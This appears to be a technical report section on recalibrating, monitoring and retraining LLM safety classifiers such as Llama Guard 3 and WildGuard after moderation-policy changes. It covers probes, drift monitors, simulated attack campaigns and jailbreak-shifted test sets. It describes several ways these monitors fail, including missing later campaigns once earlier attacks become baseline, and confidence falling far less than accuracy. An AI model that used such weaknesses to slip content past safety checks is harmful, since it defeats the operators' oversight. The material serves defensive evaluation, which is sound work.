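The tests used three classifiers on two public datasets of prompts and chatbot responses, which GPT-5-Nano labeled by applying a written policy. Adherence is the share of verdicts that match those labels, and overblocking is the share of safe items that the system blocks.

| Dataset and classifier | Adherence | Missed violations caught | Overblocking |
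|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama Guard 3 | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, WildGuard | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Beaver | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| WildGuardMix, Llama Guard 3 | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuardMix, WildGuard | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
| WildGuardMix, Beaver | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

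In three of the six pairs, the method both caught violations that had been missed and reduced overblocking. Moving a single threshold can't do both, because it always trades one for the other.

Sandoval and Topcu also gave the probes only the classifier's score, which amounts to Platt scaling for each verdict. With Llama Guard 3 on PKU-SafeRLHF, these probes caught 22% of missed violations, compared with 70% for probes that used the internal state. With Beaver, the figures were 70% and 81%. Apparently, Beaver's score ranked most of its missed violations well, but its threshold was too high for this policy. Most of Llama Guard 3's misses had scores that looked just like those of safe items.

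The test closest to a policy edit used a clause that prohibits agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if the response contains nothing harmful. Llama Guard 3 and Beaver had not been trained on such a rule, and their recall on it on PKU-SafeRLHF was about 12 points lower than on the rules they had learned. The probes raised it to within 1.8 points of the uncorrected classifiers' recall on the learned rules. A larger gap remained on WildGuardMix. WildGuard, which had learned a similar rule, started with 91% recall on PKU-SafeRLHF, and the probes did not improve it.

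This evidence is encouraging but limited. It covers one clause, and the labels came from a policy that already included it, so nobody measured the same system before and after an edit. For Beaver, the probes were no better at catching violations of the added clause than other missed violations. Detection improved more for that clause only because the classifier had missed more of its violations.

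GPT-5-Nano agreed with the datasets' human labels on 92% to 93% of items, and the probes trained on its labels learned its mistakes too. Measured against the human labels, Beaver's accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF rose from 81% to 92%, but WildGuard's on WildGuardMix fell from 98.7% to 95.7%. WildGuard had trained on some of those items, which probably inflated its starting figure. An operator whose classifier already agrees with reviewers better than the judge does could make it worse by refitting it to the judge's labels.

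Although the probes are small, the researchers used 80% of each dataset, roughly 13,000 and 9,400 labeled items, to fit and calibrate them. Labeling that many items is cheap with a model as judge but expensive with human reviewers, and the researchers didn't test how well the initial fit works with only a few hundred. The operator also needs access to the classifier's internal state, which rules out most classifiers that companies offer only through an interface.

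### Monitoring and repair

The probes can also monitor traffic without new labels. If they are calibrated, their average estimate for each verdict equals the share of those verdicts that are correct. Sandoval and Topcu count how often the estimates fall below 0.5 or 0.95 and raise an alarm when the counts stay above normal. This closely resembles the CUSUM procedure for violation rates.

They tested this on Llama Guard 3 by simulating ten attack campaigns, each drawn from a category of harm absent from the probes' training data. After 2,000 normal items, the campaign's share of traffic grew steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the share had reached 11.5%. By then, about 400 items from the campaign would have arrived.

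It raised false alarms on 14 of 90 streams without a campaign (15.6%). Each stream had 19,000 items, so at that rate a service with 100,000 messages a day could expect a false alarm on more than half of days. An ordinary statistical test on the classifier's own scores also detected all 100 campaigns, slightly later, at a share of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms. For detection alone, the simpler test looks at least as good.

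Neither monitor can notice a pure rule change, because the internal state, like the score, depends only on the message.

After an alarm, the operator labels 300 items from the current traffic, refits the probes and tests them on another 300. The update passes if recall and overblocking are no more than five points worse than before the campaign. Otherwise the operator labels 300 more, up to four times. On WildGuardMix, 79 of 100 episodes passed within this limit, with a median of 600 labels. Without the limit, 87 passed.

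Some of these episodes hardly count as repairs. Recall was higher after the update in only 44 of the 79 episodes, and the median improvement was 1.4 points. The pass mark is also uncertain, because recall measured on 300 items has a standard error of three to seven points, about as large as the permitted drop.

The campaigns were all artificial, and the researchers chose when each began, how fast it grew and what it contained. Each example was a single prompt and response in English. Real campaigns overlap, and people change their wording in response to what the classifier blocks. When Sandoval and Topcu ran several campaigns in a row, the monitor missed the last campaign in two of the five sequences because its definition of normal traffic by then included the earlier attacks.

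### Retraining

If neither the score nor the internal state distinguishes the newly banned content, the operator has to change the classifier. Fine-tuning continues training the classifier on examples labelled under the new rules. Unlike a calibration map, it can change how the classifier ranks content.

Messoudi and Mansar fine-tuned Kev, a decision model with 0.8 billion parameters, on about 10,000 examples from several tasks, which took 37 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Only 400 of the examples were for recognising unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work, yet Kev's AUC on that task rose from 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.94. Applying an increasing function to Kev's original scores could not have produced this gain, because AUC depends only on how the scores rank the examples.

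Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 once, to handle a disinformation campaign for which refitting the probes had not been enough. Training on 480 items took about six minutes and raised recall by around six points, but overblocking also rose, from 4.7% to 7.5%. After they refitted the probes, overblocking fell to about 3%, and the system met the original standard in all five training runs. But the unmodified classifier with refitted probes also met the standard on a larger test set, so the fine-tuning may have been unnecessary.

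Fine-tuning changes the classifier's scores, so the operator has to refit the calibration map and choose new thresholds. The operator also has to relabel or remove old training examples whose labels conflict with the new rule. If the messaging service adds 500 comparisons labelled "violating" to a training set with 5,000 old ones labelled "allowed", the classifier will mostly learn the old rule.

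Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025, are trained on data generated from the rules. Developers write a "constitution" that describes acceptable and unacceptable kinds of content in ordinary language. A language model writes example prompts and responses for each kind, further steps vary them by paraphrasing and translating, and the classifier trains on the results. When the rules change, the developers edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifier. In a later version, as Sandoval and Topcu describe it, the classifier is a set of linear probes on the chatbot's internal activations, so there is much less to retrain.

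Synthetic data suits a new category because the operator doesn't have to wait for people to post violations. For the ban on dehumanising comparisons, a model could write thousands of examples in a day, along with similar but harmless messages about pest control. But any gaps or errors in how the model interprets the category will carry over into the examples. Synthetic data also tends to contain far more violations than real traffic, so the scores need prior correction. To check for both problems, the operator still needs real messages labelled under the new rules.

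### Which remedy for which edit

| Type of edit | What the old score can do | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording that changes no labels | Everything it did before | None, once a labelled sample confirms that no labels changed |
| Moved severity line | Usually ranks the changed items well | New threshold, with Platt scaling or isotonic regression |
| Wider ban | Ranks some of the changed items | Lower threshold if reviewers have time, then probes or fine-tuning |
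| Narrower ban | Often can't separate newly allowed items from those still banned | Probes on flagged items, then fine-tuning |
| Exception for a context | Little, unless the classifier already reacts to the context | Probes if they detect the context, otherwise fine-tuning on pairs that differ only in context |
| New category | Little or nothing | Retraining on generated examples, with a policy-reading classifier in the meantime |

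Many revisions combine several types of edit, as Meta's did in January 2025. If a classifier gives only one score for all hate speech, lowering the threshold to enforce a widened rule also catches more of the content that a narrowed rule now allows. An operator that expects such revisions is better off with a separate score for each rule, so that it can refit one without changing the others.

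## Checking calibration after a policy update without fresh labels

On the first day of the ban on dehumanising comparisons, the messaging service's operator has no human-labelled sample drawn to measure the new rule. It does have other data, such as the flag rate, reviewers' decisions on flagged messages, appeals and user reports. Some of these cannot change as a result of a new rule, and others change in ways that are easy to misread.

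### What each signal shows

The table compares the surge in threats with two edits to the rule. The widened rule adds comparisons to a ban on threats, and the narrowed rule removes them again. The figures are for a hypothetical service that blocks flagged messages automatically, where one in ten people whose message is wrongly blocked appeals and wins, and recipients report 2% of the threats and comparisons that reach them. They also rest on the assumption that reviewers and the judge, a model that reads the current policy, make no mistakes.

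| Signal | Surge in threats | Widened rule | Narrowed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 2.47% → 4.24% | No change | No change |
| Average score | 1.0% → 1.6% | No change | No change |
| Average confidence | 99.0% → 98.4% | No change | No change |
| Flag rate in one subgroup | Rises if the threats are concentrated there | No change | No change |
| Flags that reviewers confirm | 36% → 64% | 36% → 61% | 61% → 36% |
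| Blocks overturned on appeal, per day | 157 → 154 | 157 → 97 | 97 → 157 |
| User reports upheld, per day | 2 → 6 | 2 → 30 | 30 → 2 |
| Unflagged messages that the judge calls violating, per day | 100 → 300 | 100 → 1,500 | 1,500 → 100 |

The first four rows depend only on the messages and their scores, so a change to the rules alone cannot affect them, just as it cannot trigger the Regime-Conditional Verification monitor. Monitoring a subgroup, such as messages that mention an ethnic group, makes a local surge easier to spot but doesn't help detect a rule change.

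For the other four rows, a person or an automated system has to apply the new policy. Reviewers confirm almost the same share of flags after the surge (64%) as after the widening (61%), so the operator also has to check the flag rate to tell the two apart. If the confirmation rate jumps on the day of the edit while the flag rate stays flat, the labels have probably changed rather than the traffic.

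That conclusion depends on reviewers switching to the new policy on time. If half of them still apply the old one, the group will confirm about 49% of flags. The confirmation rate can also change without a policy edit. In its report for the third quarter of 2025, quoted by The Post Millennial, Meta said that measured violations had risen in some areas largely because better reviewer training and new workflows changed how reviewers labelled the samples.

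User reports are the only human signal in the table that covers messages the classifier let through. Recipients were already sending about 30 relevant reports a day before the definition widened, but reviewers rejected 28 of them because the policy still allowed comparisons. The operator should therefore track how many reports reviewers uphold, and on which subjects, as well as how many arrive.

However, user reports are a poor measure of how common violations are. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to violating content. Across policies, that share correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. One reason they give is that some people don't report content they went looking for. For example, members of a group chat who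 all enjoy comparing an ethnic group to vermin may never report the messages.

### Tests of monitors that need no labels

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor that compares a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier scores. The monitor uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two sets' cumulative distributions. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five shifted sets, such as paraphrases of harmful prompts or real jailbreaks. Leong ran 800 tests with four safety classifiers.

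In 86.8% of the tests, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without the change. With the shorter window, the alarm came an average of about 40 prompts after the change. The other tests all failed because the monitor raised an alarm too early or also raised one on the unchanged stream, not because it missed the change.

The result shows changes in scores, and Leong says explicitly that it does not measure lost accuracy. The traffic went from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, a far larger change than most operators will ever see. One of the shifted sets placed harmful passages deep in long conversations, but the test software kept only the first 1,000 characters, so 200 of the 300 examples contained only harmless text. With all four classifiers, the monitor detected this set faster than it detected the paraphrased harmful prompts.

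Smaller changes were harder to detect. In a simulation with one classifier, the monitor reached 80% detection only when shifted prompts made up at least 20% of traffic. The surge in threats adds two percentage points. CUSUM detected shifted prompts at 4% of traffic but needed around 930 prompts.

Ordinary variety in traffic also caused false alarms. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the alarm level on a representative sample of the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. If an operator skips that step, an alarm on the day of a policy edit may only reflect people writing more fiction than usual.

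In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity classifier on earlier comments from news sites and used several monitors to compare a later batch with them. The monitor of overall wording read 0.08, below its alarm level of 0.30. But two other monitors fired, because the share of comments that attacked people's identity had risen by 3.3 percentage points and the share that were toxic but missed by the classifier had risen by 1.2 points.

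Xin and colleagues correctly conclude that a global monitor can miss a harm that grows in one area, but both monitors that fired used human annotations. The three that used only the classifier's outputs (uncertainty, average score and flag rate) did not fire either. The experiment is therefore better evidence for labelling sensitive subgroups than for adding label-free monitors. The alarm threshold for overall wording was also very high. The distance in wording reached only 0.28 even when Xin and colleagues switched to a completely different dataset of adversarial hate speech, which set off all three output monitors.

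Confidence can also fall much less than accuracy, as Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) showed in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a simple toxicity classifier on embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. To imitate an update of the language model, they added small random changes to the embeddings and left the classifier unchanged. Its accuracy fell to 51.7%, about as good as guessing on their balanced test set, while its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The classifier was more than 80% confident in 72% of its errors.

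An operator would easily notice a 12-point drop in average confidence over thousands of messages, so this failure was not completely silent, but the drop greatly understated the damage. The changes were also artificial, and Sahoo and colleagues warn that real updates may behave differently. They recommend checking a classifier on labelled data at every model update. An operator who edits the policy and updates the underlying model on the same day will find it hard to tell which change caused a problem.

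### Why a widened rule is harder to notice

When the messaging service narrows its rule, the old classifier wrongly blocks 600 more messages a day, and any of their senders may complain. In the table, overturned blocks rise from 97 to 157 a day, far more than chance would explain. The rise may take longer to appear in practice, because senders have to know that the service blocked their message and that the rule now allows it. If reviewers check flags before the service blocks anything, they catch these mistakes first, and the confirmation rate drops instead.

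After the definition widens, the 1,400 new misses are in traffic that nobody reviews, and their senders have no reason to appeal. Reviewers confirm more flags and overturn fewer blocks, so a dashboard built on reviewed messages would show the classifier improving even though recall has fallen from 90% to 50%.

A random sample of all content does reveal the misses, because it includes what the classifier let through. YouTube estimates its violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules, from a sample that reviewers label. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* warns that the rate may rise temporarily after a policy update, while the company's systems learn to catch newly banned content. That rise is useful information, but measuring it requires fresh labels.

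### Learning only from reviewed content

Any system that recalibrates itself from reviewers' decisions has the same blind spot. If reviewers see only flagged messages, the operator can correct the calibration curve above the threshold but learns nothing about the 97,530 messages a day below it.

Meta built a system to reduce this problem, which Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022) describe in *Bandits for Online Calibration*. At the end of 2021, about 15,000 reviewers were judging more than two million pieces of content a day. Many separate risk models selected that content, and their scores were not comparable. The system worked as follows:

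1. Divide each risk model's scores into bins. For each bin, use past reviews to estimate how severe content with those scores turns out to be.
2. Add a margin to each estimate. The fewer reviews a bin has, the larger the margin.
3. Give each piece of content the highest of its adjusted estimates, and use that, together with its predicted views, to decide what reviewers see next.
4. Update the estimates every five minutes with the new decisions.

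The margin can lift content from a bin with few reviews above content from one with many, so reviewers see it and the system learns what the less-reviewed bin contains. In an August 2021 test, the total value of the content sent to reviewers, measured by severity and predicted views, was 13% higher than under the previous system. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.9% to 25.2%.

Avadhanula and colleagues also gave older labels exponentially less weight, partly because Meta regularly updates its rules. This lets a calibration curve recover from a rule change without anyone telling the system about it, but slowly. Suppose the messaging service does the same, and a label loses half its weight each day. One day after the widening, labels from the old policy still carry half the total weight, so the curve gives flagged messages a 49% chance of violating. After three days it gives them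 58%, still short of the correct 61%.

An operator who knows the date and content of an edit can do better than fading by relabelling the old comparisons and keeping everything else. Fading treats all old labels alike, although about three quarters of those on flagged messages are still correct. Exploration has limits too. Meta's system fitted each risk model's curve only to content that scored near the top for that model, so it would presumably have been slow to find newly banned content that every model scored low.

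### Before the edit: replay traffic and fix boundary cases

The most useful preparation is to have the judge label a recent day's traffic twice, once under each policy text, and then write down what should happen after the update. For the widening, the operator would predict a flat flag rate, more confirmed flags, fewer overturned blocks and more upheld reports about comparisons. If the judge also changes its verdict on many messages unrelated to the edited rule, the new wording has had a side effect that can still be fixed before the update.

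The operator also needs a fixed set of boundary cases with agreed labels under both versions of the policy. For the messaging service, the set should include comparisons that the edit bans and similar messages that stay allowed, such as complaints about rats in a building. Lu and colleagues store the reason for each decision in their case library, which would make it easier to find old cases affected by an edit.

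Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) describe a similar process in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*. Experts keep a trusted set of labelled content and relabel it under the new policy before any enforcement changes. Comparing the old and new labels shows how many items move in each direction. Pinterest then measures its human teams and language models against only the new labels.

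Tian and colleagues also regularly run the same model and prompt on the same version of the set. A change in the results then suggests a software fault, a changed dependency or randomness in the model. The messaging service should do this with its judge, or it may mistake a change in the judge for a change in what people send.

Experts have to label the boundary cases, but the set can be small and labeled in advance. This set can't replace a random sample because it deliberately overrepresents rare and difficult cases. A judge that gets 90% of them right may do much better or much worse on live traffic. The replay depends on traffic after the edit resembling traffic before it, and on the judge applying the new text as reviewers will.

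### On the day: compare the classifier and the judge by score band

The operator should group the day's messages by classifier score and have the judge label each group under both the old and new policy texts. For each group, adding the change in the share of messages labeled as violations to the old calibration curve gives a provisional new curve. An overall disagreement rate between classifier and judge doesn't show where the curve has moved.

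The next table does this for three score bands. The judge flags 90% of violations and passes 98% of allowed messages under either policy text. The middle band contains half of the comparisons and 5% of the harmless messages, as in the earlier example of a lower threshold.

| Score band | Messages | Judge, old text | Judge, new text | Old curve plus difference | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
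| Flagged | 2,470 | 34.1% | 55.4% | 57.8% | 60.7% |
| Just below the threshold | 5,850 | 2.0% | 17.0% | 15.0% | 17.1% |
| All other messages | 91,680 | 2.10% | 2.48% | 0.49% | 0.55% |

The provisional curve is slightly too low everywhere but has the right shape. It implies a recall of 52%, close to the true 50%. Using only the judge's labels under the new text would give an estimated recall of 30%, because the judge wrongly marks about 1,800 harmless messages in the lowest band as violations. Taking the difference removes most of those mistakes.

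Reviewers' ordinary work provides a check on the top row. They confirm 61% of flags, close to the 58% the provisional curve predicts. If they confirmed only 40%, either the judge would be reading the rule too broadly or many reviewers would still be using the old one, and the boundary cases would help show which. The two lower rows have no comparable check.

This step assumes that the old curve was correct and that the judge's error rates are the same under both texts and in every band. The second assumption is weaker. The table also cannot reveal errors that the judge shares with the classifier.

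### In later weeks: separate people's response from the rule

Once people learn about a ban, some of them will stop sending the banned content, and others will disguise it. Suppose that four weeks after the edit the service carries 1,200 comparisons a day instead of 2,000, with everything else the same apart from a few more harmless messages. The operator can separate the effect of the rule from people's response by applying both policy texts to both periods. With an accurate judge, the violation rates are:

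| | Old policy text | New policy text |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic before the edit | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Traffic four weeks later | 1.0% | 2.2% |

The violation rate rises from 1.0% in the top left to 2.2% in the bottom right. The new rule added 2.0 points on unchanged traffic (top row), and the change in traffic then removed 0.8 points (right-hand column). These amounts depend on which change is counted first. The rule adds only 1.2 points to the later traffic, so the operator should use the same order in every report.

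The label-free methods would be badly wrong at this stage. With fewer comparisons, the flag rate falls to 2.24%. Adjusted classify and count, still using the old error rates, then gives a violation rate of 0.7%, a third of the true rate under the new policy.

To fill in this table later, the operator has to keep a sample of traffic from before the edit and use the same version of the judge for all four readings. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest records policy and prompt versions and periodically relabels older samples so that rates stay comparable. These practices also matter when the labeller changes. Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* that it is starting to use AI to help measure how common violating content is, and that its next reports will reflect this.

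Meta's policy changes of January 2025 show how hard this separation is when enforcement changes too. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half, while the prevalence of violating content stayed about the same in most areas. But Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise partly to people sharing more of this content and partly to its efforts to reduce enforcement mistakes. Applying both policies to stored content would have isolated the effect of any change in the rules, but not the effects of enforcement.

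Even a complete table can't prove that people responded to the rule. Comparisons may have become rarer because a news story ended. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, for example, attributes a rise in violent content on Facebook, from 0.15–0.16% in late 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, to real-world events. An operator that introduces a rule in one region first can use the others as controls if news and habits are similar there.

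Evasion is the harder problem because the table would look the same whether people had stopped making the 800 missing comparisons or were still making them in a code that the judge doesn't recognise.

### When people have to label

The operator can do without fresh labels while it only needs to know roughly which way an edit moved precision and recall, and while the judge, the boundary cases and reviewers' decisions agree. It needs people in several situations:

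- Reviewers confirm a very different share of flags from the one that the judge predicted, or the judge fails many boundary cases.
- The operator wants to block newly banned content automatically, or has to publish a violation rate.
- The rule is so rarely broken that the judge's false positives could outnumber the real violations.
- The edit depends on something the judge cannot see, such as whether the sender is a news organisation.
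- Comparisons appear to have dropped sharply, and the operator has to find out whether people stopped sending them or disguised them.

Pinterest also checks its automated measurements. Dobi and colleagues send a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. Before accepting an unexpected change in the measured rate as real, they have the model label the same items again and experts examine the violations that most affect the estimate.

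For the messaging service, the most valuable labels are on messages that the classifier let through. If people labelled 100 of these at random each day under the new policy, they would find about 11 violations in the first week, compared with about one under the old policy. Seven hundred labels are too few to estimate recall precisely, but they would show that the classifier lets through more violations under the wider policy, even if the judge had missed the change completely.
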